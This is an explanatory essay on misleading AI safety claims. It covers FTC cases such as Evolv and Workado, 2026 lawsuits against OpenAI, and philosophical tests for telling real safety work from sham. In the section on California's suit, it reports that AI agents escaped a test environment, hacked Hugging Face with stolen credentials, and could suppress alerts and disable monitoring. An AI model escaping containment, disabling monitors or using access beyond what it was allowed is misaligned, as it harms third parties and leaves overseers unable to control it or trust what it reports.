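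Another proposal, from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), is to grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At present, "independently evaluated" can describe both an afternoon with a finished chatbot and eleven weeks inside the company, and a grade would let buyers tell them apart. The grade would reflect only how thorough the audit was, so a company could truthfully advertise a high-level audit even if the results were bad.

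## When is a false safety claim against the law?

An outside evaluator sees only what an AI company agrees to show, but a government can subpoena the company's records and sue if its advertising doesn't match them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does this under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has used the law against sellers of weapons scanners, text detectors and facial recognition, and in 2026 it began investigating the largest AI developers.

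### Deception and substantiation

The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines deception as a seller's claim or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Implied claims count too. For example, a company that markets a talking rabbit for toddlers implies that the toy is safe for them.

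A seller can also break the law by making a true claim without adequate evidence. Anyone who advertises an objective fact about a product must already have that evidence, a duty called substantiation. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the seller lacked the evidence, without showing that the product fails. This rule suits products whose quality buyers can't judge, because it makes the seller responsible for testing.

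To decide how much evidence a claim needs, the FTC considers what experts in the field would expect, how much harm a false claim could do and how much testing would cost. A seller that cites a specific test result, such as "tests show 95%", needs tests that show that result.

The FTC has demanded "competent and reliable evidence" in its recent AI cases. The court order against the scanner company Evolv, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), defines the phrase. An order binds only the company it names, but it is a good guide to what the agency expects of others. The right-hand column applies the definition to an imaginary vendor of chatbot filters.

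| What the Evolv order requires of the evidence | What would not be enough for a filter vendor |
|---|---|
| The company has it, and relies on it, when it makes the claim | A test run after a customer complains |
| Qualified people gathered and evaluated it objectively | A trial by the sales team |
| The profession generally accepts that such methods give accurate results | A live demonstration |
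| There is enough of it, and it is good enough, by the standards of the field | A test with ten harmful messages |
| It supports the claim in light of all the relevant evidence | The best of five benchmark scores, with the other four left out |

A smoke alarm maker can meet this standard because engineers agree on how to test smoke alarms. As Cotra pointed out, nobody has a settled test of whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Read strictly, the standard would stop a developer from advertising that its model is safe in that sense. The developer could still report what it had observed, such as how often the model disabled a monitor in 1,000 simulated tasks. No FTC case seems to have tested this reading. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and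 expects them to require information about how the seller trained and tested the model.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells a walk-through scanner called Express that uses electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. More than 800 schools in 40 states had one by the time of the complaint, and schools made up half of the company's business, according to the FTC.

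In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceptively claiming that its Express scanner would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, and cut labor costs by 70%. Evolv also claimed that visitors wouldn't have to empty their pockets. The FTC mainly argued that Evolv had sold Express to schools as a way to avoid the trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms, when there was no way to avoid it.

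In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Evolv Express scanner. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would needlessly stop about 500 of them every morning. In 2023 Evolv added a setting meant to catch more knives, but said that it would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that guards could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC thought this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

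A second charge concerned outside testing. Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If that is right, even a school that looked for third-party evidence got a report that the vendor had edited. The order therefore covers claims about testing as well as about the scanner.

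Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. The order imposes no fine, but it permanently bans the company from making claims about its products' performance, in words or by implication, unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* quotes Evolv's interim chief executive as pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That description is generous to Evolv because, although the FTC didn't say the scanners were useless, it alleged that at average settings they failed to reliably detect guns and knives, which is the main reason schools buy them.

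### The right to cancel

The order also required Evolv to let some schools cancel multi-year contracts that had no cancellation clause. This applied to schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, except those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. The order likely excluded these schools because they had either seen the product work before committing or bought more after using it, so the advertising had probably influenced them less.

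All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but Melissa Holyoak objected to giving schools the right to cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argues that the FTC had no power to impose this term. The agency had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. Refunds and the rewriting of contracts fall under Section 19(b), which the FTC can use only if it meets further conditions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency can't get money for customers under Section 13(b). Without the order, Evolv could have collected every remaining fee from a school that quit early, so Holyoak considered the right to cancel equivalent to a refund. She added that if the term were lawful, the FTC could also use an injunction to undo a car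 dealer's sale of an extended warranty to a buyer the dealer had misled.

Ferguson thought the remedy was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but inside it. Evolv was arguably still breaking the law by holding schools to contracts it had won through deception, and an injunction can stop a continuing violation. True rescission would also have refunded the fees schools had already paid, which the order did not do. Holyoak is right that the order moved money from Evolv to the schools that canceled, but Ferguson's distinction between past and future payments is also real. No court had to choose between these views, because Evolv agreed to the terms and gave up its right to appeal. Buyers may not get their money back even when an FTC case is successful.

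When the 60-day cancellation window closed, Evolv (2025) announced that only five of the 65 eligible school customers had cancelled. Those five had 24 scanners, which brought Evolv about $445,000 a year, and all five asked to keep using them until the end of the school year. Four other customers bought more scanners.

Cera and Koppelman reported a similar mood in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, soon after the settlement. Their publisher disclosed that its affiliated investment fund owned Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news. Some of the customers they interviewed had done their own tests. The safety director of a Californian school district had police officers walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied with the results, although he said certain small knives could get through at the less sensitive settings.

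Other schools had weaker grounds for their confidence. Officials in Prince William County were encouraged that Evolv detected no guns in its first school year there, but that doesn't establish whether students brought none or the scanners missed them. Dorchester County in Maryland had better records, which Cera and Koppelman obtained. Over seven months, its scanners raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. Nearly one scan in four set off an alarm, and only about one alarm in 272 led to a weapon. A school might reasonably accept that many alarms to keep out 123 weapons, but nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. A product that ignored harmless belongings would also have raised far fewer alarms.

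The 92% who stayed are weak evidence that Evolv's advertising was accurate, because a customer can be right to keep a product that the seller oversold. A school that cancelled would have had to find, buy and staff a replacement, and then explain to parents why it was taking the scanners away.

### A text detector that was 98% accurate

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, testing put its accuracy on general content at 53%. The company had said it developed the detector using blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, which made it of little use to customers who mostly submitted marketing copy.

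CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* explains that Workado took a free model from Hugging Face rather than making its own. The damaging figure came from the model's developers, who had tested it on non-academic text. Workado could have learned that its claim was unsafe by reading the model's documentation. CyberScoop also notes that Workado's paid version promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content", so the company was selling both AI detection and a way to evade it.

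An FTC official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss", but the complaint, as CyberScoop quotes it, gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its overall accuracy. If a detector catches 53 of 100 AI-written texts and wrongly flags 2 of 100 human ones, it classifies 151 of the 200 correctly, or about 76%, and a flag from it is strong evidence that a text is AI-written. If it wrongly flags 53 of the human texts, it does no better than chance. Neither the FTC's announcement nor CyberScoop gives the false alarm rate, so we can't tell from them whether the official's comparison is right, but Workado's 98% claim was unsupported either way.

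The FTC's charge allowed for this kind of uncertainty. According to the Federal Register summary (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had not substantiated the claim when making it. Any one of these would have been enough to support the charge.

Workado also settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0. The order requires much the same evidence as Evolv's, but the evidence must also be timely and, where experts in the field would expect it, scientific. Workado must have this evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. CyberScoop takes this to mean that the company has to rerun its tests and update its software whenever it advertises, but the order's wording doesn't go that far. A month-old test may still be timely, but one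 from before the latest chatbots came out probably isn't, because a detector that recognises one model's style may miss the next one's. The same reasoning applies to a filter that a vendor tested only against last year's attacks.

Workado must also keep the evidence behind its claims, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC after one year and then annually for three more years. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, but each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088.

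### IntelliVision and OMICS

IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, settled a similar case shortly after Evolv. It had advertised the software as having no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. A claim of zero bias is unusually risky because a single well-run test that finds a difference between groups can refute it.

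All three AI companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. In 2019, however, a federal judge in Nevada ruled for the agency in a lawsuit it had filed in 2016 against OMICS, a publisher of predatory journals. The judge ruled without a trial because the evidence left no real dispute about the facts. OMICS had falsely told researchers that its journals carried out rigorous peer review, listed people as editors without their agreement, and hidden its fees until after it accepted a paper. The judge ordered OMICS and its owner to pay $50.1 million, based on what customers had paid, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2020.

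OMICS is a useful precedent for AI safety because peer review is a process rather than a measurable property of a product. The court compared OMICS's description of its peer review with its records, so it didn't have to decide whether the papers were any good. An investigator could check the claim "independent experts test every model before release" in the same way, even if nobody could say how safe the models were.

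The $50.1 million award is a less reliable precedent. The FTC won it under Section 13(b), two years before the Supreme Court ruled that the section doesn't allow such awards. If the agency brought the same case under that section today, it could stop the false claims but couldn't recover the fees.

### The cases against OpenAI

None of the companies in those cases was developing the most advanced AI models. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, an investigation it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are a kind of subpoena. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer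 harms* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on safeguards and security incidents. The FTC would need both to compare what the companies said with what they did. Ferguson, who defended the Evolv remedy, now chairs the agency. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC doesn't appear to have charged either company.

The states have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they concealed serious risks and deceived the public about ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their own consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT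 gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents the same things.

According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI replied that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that its teen version has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm and sexual content, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The average doesn't answer the states' case, because the suits are about teenagers in trouble. If a million teenagers checked their homework for five minutes and a few thousand talked to the chatbot all night, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The claim that safeguards are "designed to reduce" exposure is also modest, since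 it would be true even if they reduced it by only a tenth.

California's suit, filed on November 16, is closer to the subject of safety-washing because it concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own safety work. Some of the background is common ground. OpenAI itself announced in July that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a good deal more:

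- OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it knew the environments were flawed and broke its own internal policies.
- Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.
- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
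- It answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The state argues that the assurances broke California's Unfair Competition Law and that the testing is a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

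OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, since its rivals have the same problem, but that isn't much of a defence to the charge of deception. If OpenAI told the public that its test environments were secure when it knew they weren't, it doesn't matter that other companies' environments leaked too. OpenAI has a better defence if its assurances were more hedged than the state suggests, or if its staff believed them at the time. The company's records should help settle both points. There seems to be no ruling yet in California's case or the other states' cases.

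A win for California on this point could make safety promises more informative. If courts penalise companies that ignore their own safety frameworks, publishing one becomes riskier for a careless company than for a careful one, which is Spence's condition for a useful signal. California already has a narrower rule in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

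### Britain and the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a similar effect to the American substantiation rule. It lets a court or regulator require a trader to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. American sellers must have the evidence before they advertise, while the EU rule takes effect when an authority asks for it. British rules are closer to the American ones, because the code that the Advertising Standards Authority applies requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The authority can't fine anyone, though.

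Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court. That is a much stronger deterrent than an FTC order with no fine. British and EU law also ban certain practices outright, including displaying a trust mark without permission and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. So a regulator that finds a made-up certificate on a chatbot toy doesn't have to show that it influenced any parent.

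These rules protect consumers, but most buyers of filters and scanners are organisations. Businesses in Britain and the EU have separate, weaker protection against misleading advertising. In the United States, Section 5 covered both the schools that bought Evolv's scanners and the writers who paid for Workado's detector.

The EU has also restricted vague claims, but only environmental ones. Under a 2024 directive that was due to apply from September 27, 2026, a company can't call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also can't display a sustainability label unless a certification scheme or public authority backs it. Nothing similar covers "safe AI" or "responsible AI". Legislators could copy the label rule fairly easily, but the rule on vague words depends on agreed measures of excellence, which AI safety doesn't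 have.

### Slow cases and vague promises

Evolv's scanner missed the knife in October 2022, the FTC sued 25 months later, and the schools' right to cancel their contracts expired in March 2025. OMICS kept collecting fees for almost three years between the FTC's lawsuit and the judgment. An AI developer may replace its flagship model several times in that period, so the model a safety claim described may no longer be on sale by the time a court rules on the claim.

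The FTC brings few cases against misleading sellers. If it pursues only a small fraction of them, nearly all misleading sellers have clean records, just as honest sellers do, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a seller is honest. An FTC complaint is more informative, even when the company settles without admitting anything, because the commissioners must vote that they have reason to believe the company broke the law. The complaint is still one side's account, so a buyer should look for the test results and documents it cites.

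Vague wording also protects sellers. Courts treat some boasts as puffery, which no reasonable customer would take as a statement of fact, and "industry-leading" may well qualify. Evolv's slogans became vaguer under criticism. The company once promised to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" and later spoke of "creating safer experiences", according to a compilation by the surveillance research group IPVM that Cera and Koppelman cite. The later slogan is more honest but gives a school almost nothing to test.

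Regulators can challenge vague claims too. The law firm Hudson Cook describes a case in which the FTC challenged an education technology company's claim to have "reasonable" security measures. A hacker had got in with a former employee's administrator keys, and the general word "reasonable" gave the company little protection over such a specific failure. "Up to" claims can also mislead. In a 2012 FTC study of window advertisements, many consumers took "up to" as a promise of the maximum saving. The same objection could apply to AWS's claim that its filter blocks "up to 88%" of harmful material, though software engineers may read such figures more sceptically than homeowners do.

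### Does liability discourage disclosure?

California's suit uses OpenAI's own publications against it. According to Boone, the attorney general cites the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report from a month later that concluded more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might reasonably advise it to investigate less, or at least to publish less. Outside evaluators, journalists and buyers would then lose some of the best evidence they have. Requiring companies to substantiate their safety claims has a similar weakness, because a company that makes no such claims needs no evidence.

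Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening, and the law discourages it in some ways. California also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and leaving out an important fact can itself be deceptive. The alleged deception is the difference between OpenAI's earlier assurances and its later disclosures. A company can reduce that difference by promising less at the start, which does the public no harm.

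Legislators can weaken the incentive to keep quiet about failures by making reports compulsory, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage for reporting theirs. SB 53 already requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. Curi reports that in October a White House task force co-chaired by Ferguson announced a mandate for all AI companies to notify it of incidents immediately. Legislators could also borrow a rule from aviation. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can still prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI incident reports would encourage candour, but it would need an exception for false advertising. Otherwise a company could advertise a safeguard it knew had failed, report the failure in confidence, and keep the report from customers who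 had believed the advertisement.

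## Can real safety work be defined apart from sham?

A foundation that funds AI safety research has to decide what counts as safety work, while a court can decide whether a company kept its safety promises without settling that question. Philosophers have argued for about a century over a similar question, the demarcation problem, which asks what separates science from its imitations. They haven't settled it, but some of the tests they proposed work fairly well on sellers' claims.

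### Popper's risky predictions

In 1919 Karl Popper, later a philosopher of science, told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child, and credited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that, with this case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

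In *Science* (1957), Popper discusses how to recognise a scientific theory. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child (he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime) and a man who dies saving one (he needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue). No behaviour could count against the theory, so further cases that fitted it did not support it. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it, a property called falsifiability.

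A vendor that says its filter "helps keep conversations safe" is in Adler's position, because however many harmful messages get through, the filter may have helped with the others. A bad result can refute the claim that the filter "blocks at least 95% of the messages on this list." Popper also described how people rescue a theory after a bad result, by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory. If the filter catches only 80%, the vendor can say that the messages it missed were not really harmful. People can rescue any claim this way, but they weaken it each time.

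A claim is falsifiable if evidence could count against it. A falsifiable claim can still be false, as with the claim that the Earth is flat. An unfalsifiable claim may also contain some truth, and Popper thought that Freud and Adler, whose theories he considered unfalsifiable, had seen certain things correctly.

### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that good scientists don't behave as Popper's test requires. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, he points out that Newton's theory couldn't properly explain the moon's motion when Newton published it, yet scientists didn't abandon it. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks whether the atmosphere has distorted the view, or proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it off course. Such proposals have led astronomers to real planets, even though they look like the kind of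 rescue Popper disliked.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each made up of a few core ideas, adjustable assumptions around them and methods for solving problems. A progressive programme predicts surprising facts that turn out to be true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict that a comet would return. In a degenerating programme, people only adjust the theory to fit what has already happened. Lakatos's example is Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist revolution in an advanced industrial country and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia.

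The distinction also applies to safety products. Two vendors might sell filters that both miss harmful requests written in verse. The first vendor adds poetry to the list of exclusions in its user guide, then adds Welsh a month later. The second works out that its filter checks each sentence separately, predicts that it will also miss instructions spread over several messages, tests this, and fixes both faults. Only the second vendor seems to understand its product, even though both filters failed the same test.

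Lakatos's method is hard to use when a buyer has to decide soon. He denied that it offers "instant rationality", since a programme may need decades to succeed, and he set no deadline. He didn't even think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme, provided that its record stays public. A buyer who can't wait to see whether a programme succeeds can still ask to see that record.

### Laudan's objection and the replies

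In 1983 the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that people should stop trying to define science. He held that a proper definition needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so that every science meets them and nothing else does. A condition that is only necessary can't show that something is a science, and one that is only sufficient can't show that something isn't. Having lungs, for example, is necessary for being a dog, which rules out a trout but doesn't make a cat a dog. Laudan thought that the sciences differ too much in their methods for any complete set of conditions to fit them all. He wanted people to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask how well the evidence supports each claim.

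The variety of the sciences makes a tidy definition unlikely but doesn't prove one impossible, and people use plenty of other words without one. Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry, who edited a book of replies to Laudan in 2013, both defend the distinction between science and pseudoscience without a sharp border. Pigliucci treats "science" as a family-resemblance term, meaning that the sciences share overlapping features, as relatives might share a nose or a chin, with no single feature common to all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* likewise describes both "science" and "pseudoscience" as very hard to define precisely except as family-resemblance terms.

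Boudry borrows a Norse legend in which the god Loki bets his head and loses. Loki tells the winners that they may take his head but none of his neck, and he keeps both because nobody can agree where one ends and the other begins. Loki still has a head, even though its border is vague. A family-resemblance account also leaves a vague border because it doesn't specify how many features are enough, so a vendor near that border has both the room and a strong incentive to argue that its product qualifies.

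Sven Ove Hansson proposed necessary and sufficient conditions for calling a statement pseudoscientific: it concerns a matter within science's domain, it is too unreliable to be trusted at all, and it belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present that doctrine as the most reliable knowledge on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* notes that a definition of this kind needs extra criteria for each discipline before anyone can fully apply it. Most of the work lies in specifying those criteria, because an astronomer and a psychiatrist check reliability in different ways.

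Hansson's third condition applies well to AI safety. An unreliable filter is a sham if its maker sells it as proven protection, but not if its maker offers it as an experiment. The second condition, which requires a sham to be wholly unreliable, is too strict for commercial products because it would exclude a filter that stops half of what its maker promises. Researchers also don't yet have the extra criteria needed to apply it to the hardest claims, such as whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

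According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers agree much more about which cases are pseudoscience than about why, so they can test a proposed definition on a settled case such as astrology. People in AI safety would probably agree that an invented audit is a sham, but they disagree about whole areas of research, so they have fewer settled cases to test a definition on.

### How an international group defined predatory journals

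Researchers who study predatory journals needed a definition for practical reasons. *Predatory journals*, a 2019 comment in *Nature* by Agnes Grudniewicz, David Moher and 33 colleagues, compares their situation to one that doctors once faced. Doctors had three definitions of an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's largest artery. Estimates of how common the condition was varied fourfold depending on the definition, so nobody could say with confidence how many people needed a risky operation.

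Forty-three people from ten countries, including publishers, librarians, funders and patients, met in Ottawa for two days in April 2019. They answered three rounds of a survey designed to bring a group towards agreement, talked for 12 hours, and revised the text twice more. They agreed that predatory journals and publishers put self-interest ahead of scholarship and are characterised by four features:

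- They give false or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor.
- They depart from best editorial and publishing practice, for instance by having no policy on retractions.
- They lack transparency about matters such as fees and how editors make decisions.
- They solicit papers aggressively and indiscriminately, often from people in unrelated fields.

The group joined the last feature to the others with "and/or", so a journal can qualify as predatory without it. According to Cukier and colleagues, the group recognised that not all predatory journals meet every criterion, or meet each to the same degree. In effect, it defined predatory journals by family resemblance and set no minimum score.

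It also left out three criteria that many people would have put first. It omitted journal quality because an honest journal with little money can be as low in quality as a predatory one. It omitted intent to deceive because intent is hard to establish and may not matter once a journal shows most of the other features. Most controversially, it omitted the quality of peer review, which it described as "currently impossible to assess" because many legitimate journals also keep their reviews private.

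Aromataris and Stern (2020), in *Supporting a definition of predatory publishing*, welcomed the definition but noted that many existing checklists cover peer review, which the group had left out. *Another step towards defining predatory journals* (2019), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), called some of the omissions surprising but argued that other parts of the definition cover them. A journal that has to be transparent can be asked for evidence of its reviews, and a false claim of peer review is false information. This answers much of the complaint. Whether someone can assess peer review also depends on what evidence they can see. In the OMICS case, the court could compare the publisher's promises with its internal records.

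The neuroscientist Björn Brembs criticized the definition from the opposite direction. In *Elsevier now officially a predatory publisher* (2019), he went through it point by point and concluded that Elsevier, one of the largest and most established publishers, met all of it. His evidence includes nine fake journals that Elsevier once published, secrecy clauses in its subscription contracts and invitations to write outside one's field. Some of this is a stretch, because a confidential price is different from a hidden author's fee. But he found a real weakness. The definition has no threshold, so a determined critic can fit it to almost any big publisher, and the verdict then applies to that publisher's good journals as well as its bad ones.

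The InterAcademy Partnership's *Combatting Predatory Academic Journals and Conferences* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a journal is predatory with a spectrum. It runs from outright fraud, through well-meant but poor journals, to questionable conduct at reputable ones, such as setting up a second tier of journals that will publish rejected papers for a fee. The report's working group argues that lists of good and bad journals penalise newer titles and overlook bad practices at older ones. Of the more than 1,800 researchers who volunteered for its survey, 14% admitted using a predatory journal or conference and another 10% didn't know whether they had. A spectrum suits an author choosing where to publish, but it is less useful to a university deciding whether a paper counts towards a promotion, because the university still has to draw a line.

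### Safety work as whatever capability doesn't bring

A commenter replying to Vaintrob worried that the term "safety-washing" would be used to attack rival approaches to AI safety. The commenter contrasted it with greenwashing, arguing that people can look at a company's carbon emissions or treatment of animals but can't objectively say that an AI company is doing safety wrong. Vaintrob agreed that this was a danger but doubted that the right approaches to climate or farming are that clear.

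The journal group also discussed a harder case, in which three developers work on sexist outputs for different reasons. One may treat the work as practice for controlling more dangerous behaviour, another may think sexism is bad in itself, and a third may choose the problem because it is easier than the others and still counts as "safety" in public. All three could produce the same software. They differ only in their motives, which the group had good reason to leave out of its definition.

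The objection is sound when applied to whole approaches to safety. But a buyer doesn't need a theory of correct safety work to recognise that a vendor has invented a certificate or never tested its filter.

Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as a set of clearly specified goals that are "empirically separable" from general gains in capability. They test for this by correlating safety scores with capability scores. They argue that if a property improves anyway as models grow, researchers should leave it to the developers and work on problems that growth won't solve. They also attribute some safety-washing to reputation, because work by a well-known safety team tends to count as safety research even when it would be seen as ordinary capability research under other authors' names.

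Their definition excludes some work that many researchers regard as central to safety, such as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check. Researchers in this area often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Scores on these tests correlated with capability at 78% and 89%, so Ren and colleagues class both as capability tests and consider the area highly open to safety-washing.

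The correlation shows that more capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but a good oversight experiment uses the questions to measure how much a method of supervision helps non-experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that non-experts answer 40% of the questions correctly alone, 55% with advice from an AI model, and 70% after hearing two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers. The model is no more capable in the third case than in the second, so the extra 15 points come from the method of supervision.

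Ren and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that current tests of oversight don't isolate its benefit and that rules such as "compare methods on the same model" have a poor record because later researchers ignore them. That is a fair reason to distrust an advertised GPQA score but a weak one to exclude the whole field, because a reader can check whether a particular experiment compared methods on the same model.

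A definition of safety research that excludes work on anything that improves with capability can also exclude successful safety work. If someone invented a training method that made models resist manipulation, every developer adopted it, and it worked best on the largest models, resistance to manipulation would rise with capability. Further work on it would then stop counting as safety research. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise researchers to move on to other problems. That is sensible advice about where to spend the next grant, but it is an odd way to define safety research, since smoke alarms are still safety equipment when every house has one.

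Laudan's point about necessary conditions also applies to the separability test. A low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, so the test can rule out some work but can't show that the rest makes anyone safer.

In *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation*, Blunt proposes accepting that there are several demarcation questions and that each needs its own criteria. Separability is a good test for a foundation that wants to know whether a safety gain would have happened without its money, but it doesn't help a hospital find out whether a model will make fewer dangerous mistakes.

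### Judging the claim and the seller's conduct

Laudan's advice to examine claims one at a time suits buyers better than any definition of the field. Three questions cover most of what the philosophers found useful: whether the claim is specific, whether a test could refute it, and whether the seller reports failures and changes course in response.

The cases already described can be sorted fairly well. Workado's accuracy claim was specific and testable, and a published test had already undercut it. Evolv made its slogans vaguer when criticized, which is close to what Popper meant by rescuing a theory by reducing its content. But Evolv also warned customers that its scanner would still miss some knives, so its conduct was better than its slogans. Moonshot gave exact scores, although outsiders can't check all of them. A single verdict on any of these companies would hide these differences.

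An irrelevant claim, like the toymaker's about the bear's eyes, can pass all three questions, so the buyer also has to ask whether the claim concerns the harm that matters. Other claims can't be tested in time. If a developer promises that its model would never help to overthrow a government, only a real attempt would settle whether that is true, so the most a buyer can demand beforehand is a prediction about how the model will behave in a simulation.

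Asking about failures can also backfire. To someone who only counts failures, a company that publishes them looks worse than a rival that hides them. The changes that follow a failure are a better sign. TRUSTe did not require a single change, which is more damning than the number of complaints it received.

Judging claims one by one is also slower than approving or rejecting a whole company, since a large vendor may make fifty claims. A buyer can save most of that work by starting with the one or two claims that are essential to the decision to buy.

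### Choosing between experts

A non-specialist often can't tell whether a test was fair, and ends up choosing between experts who disagree. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of them (including their qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman knew that a layperson can't follow every technical argument, but anyone can notice when one expert answers an objection and the other repeats the original point. This is weaker evidence in public debates, because a well-coached speaker can sound more convincing than a better-informed one, and the large AI companies can afford the coaching.

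Counting experts is only useful if they formed their views independently. If ten followers would repeat whatever their teacher believed, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence to the teacher's word. A legislator who hears the same reassurance from six researchers should ask whether they examined the evidence separately or all read one company's report. Qualifications are less informative in AI safety than in medicine, since nobody licenses AI safety experts. Experts' interests are easier to find out, but they do little to show whom to trust when nearly everyone with inside knowledge works or has worked for a developer, or depends on one for access.

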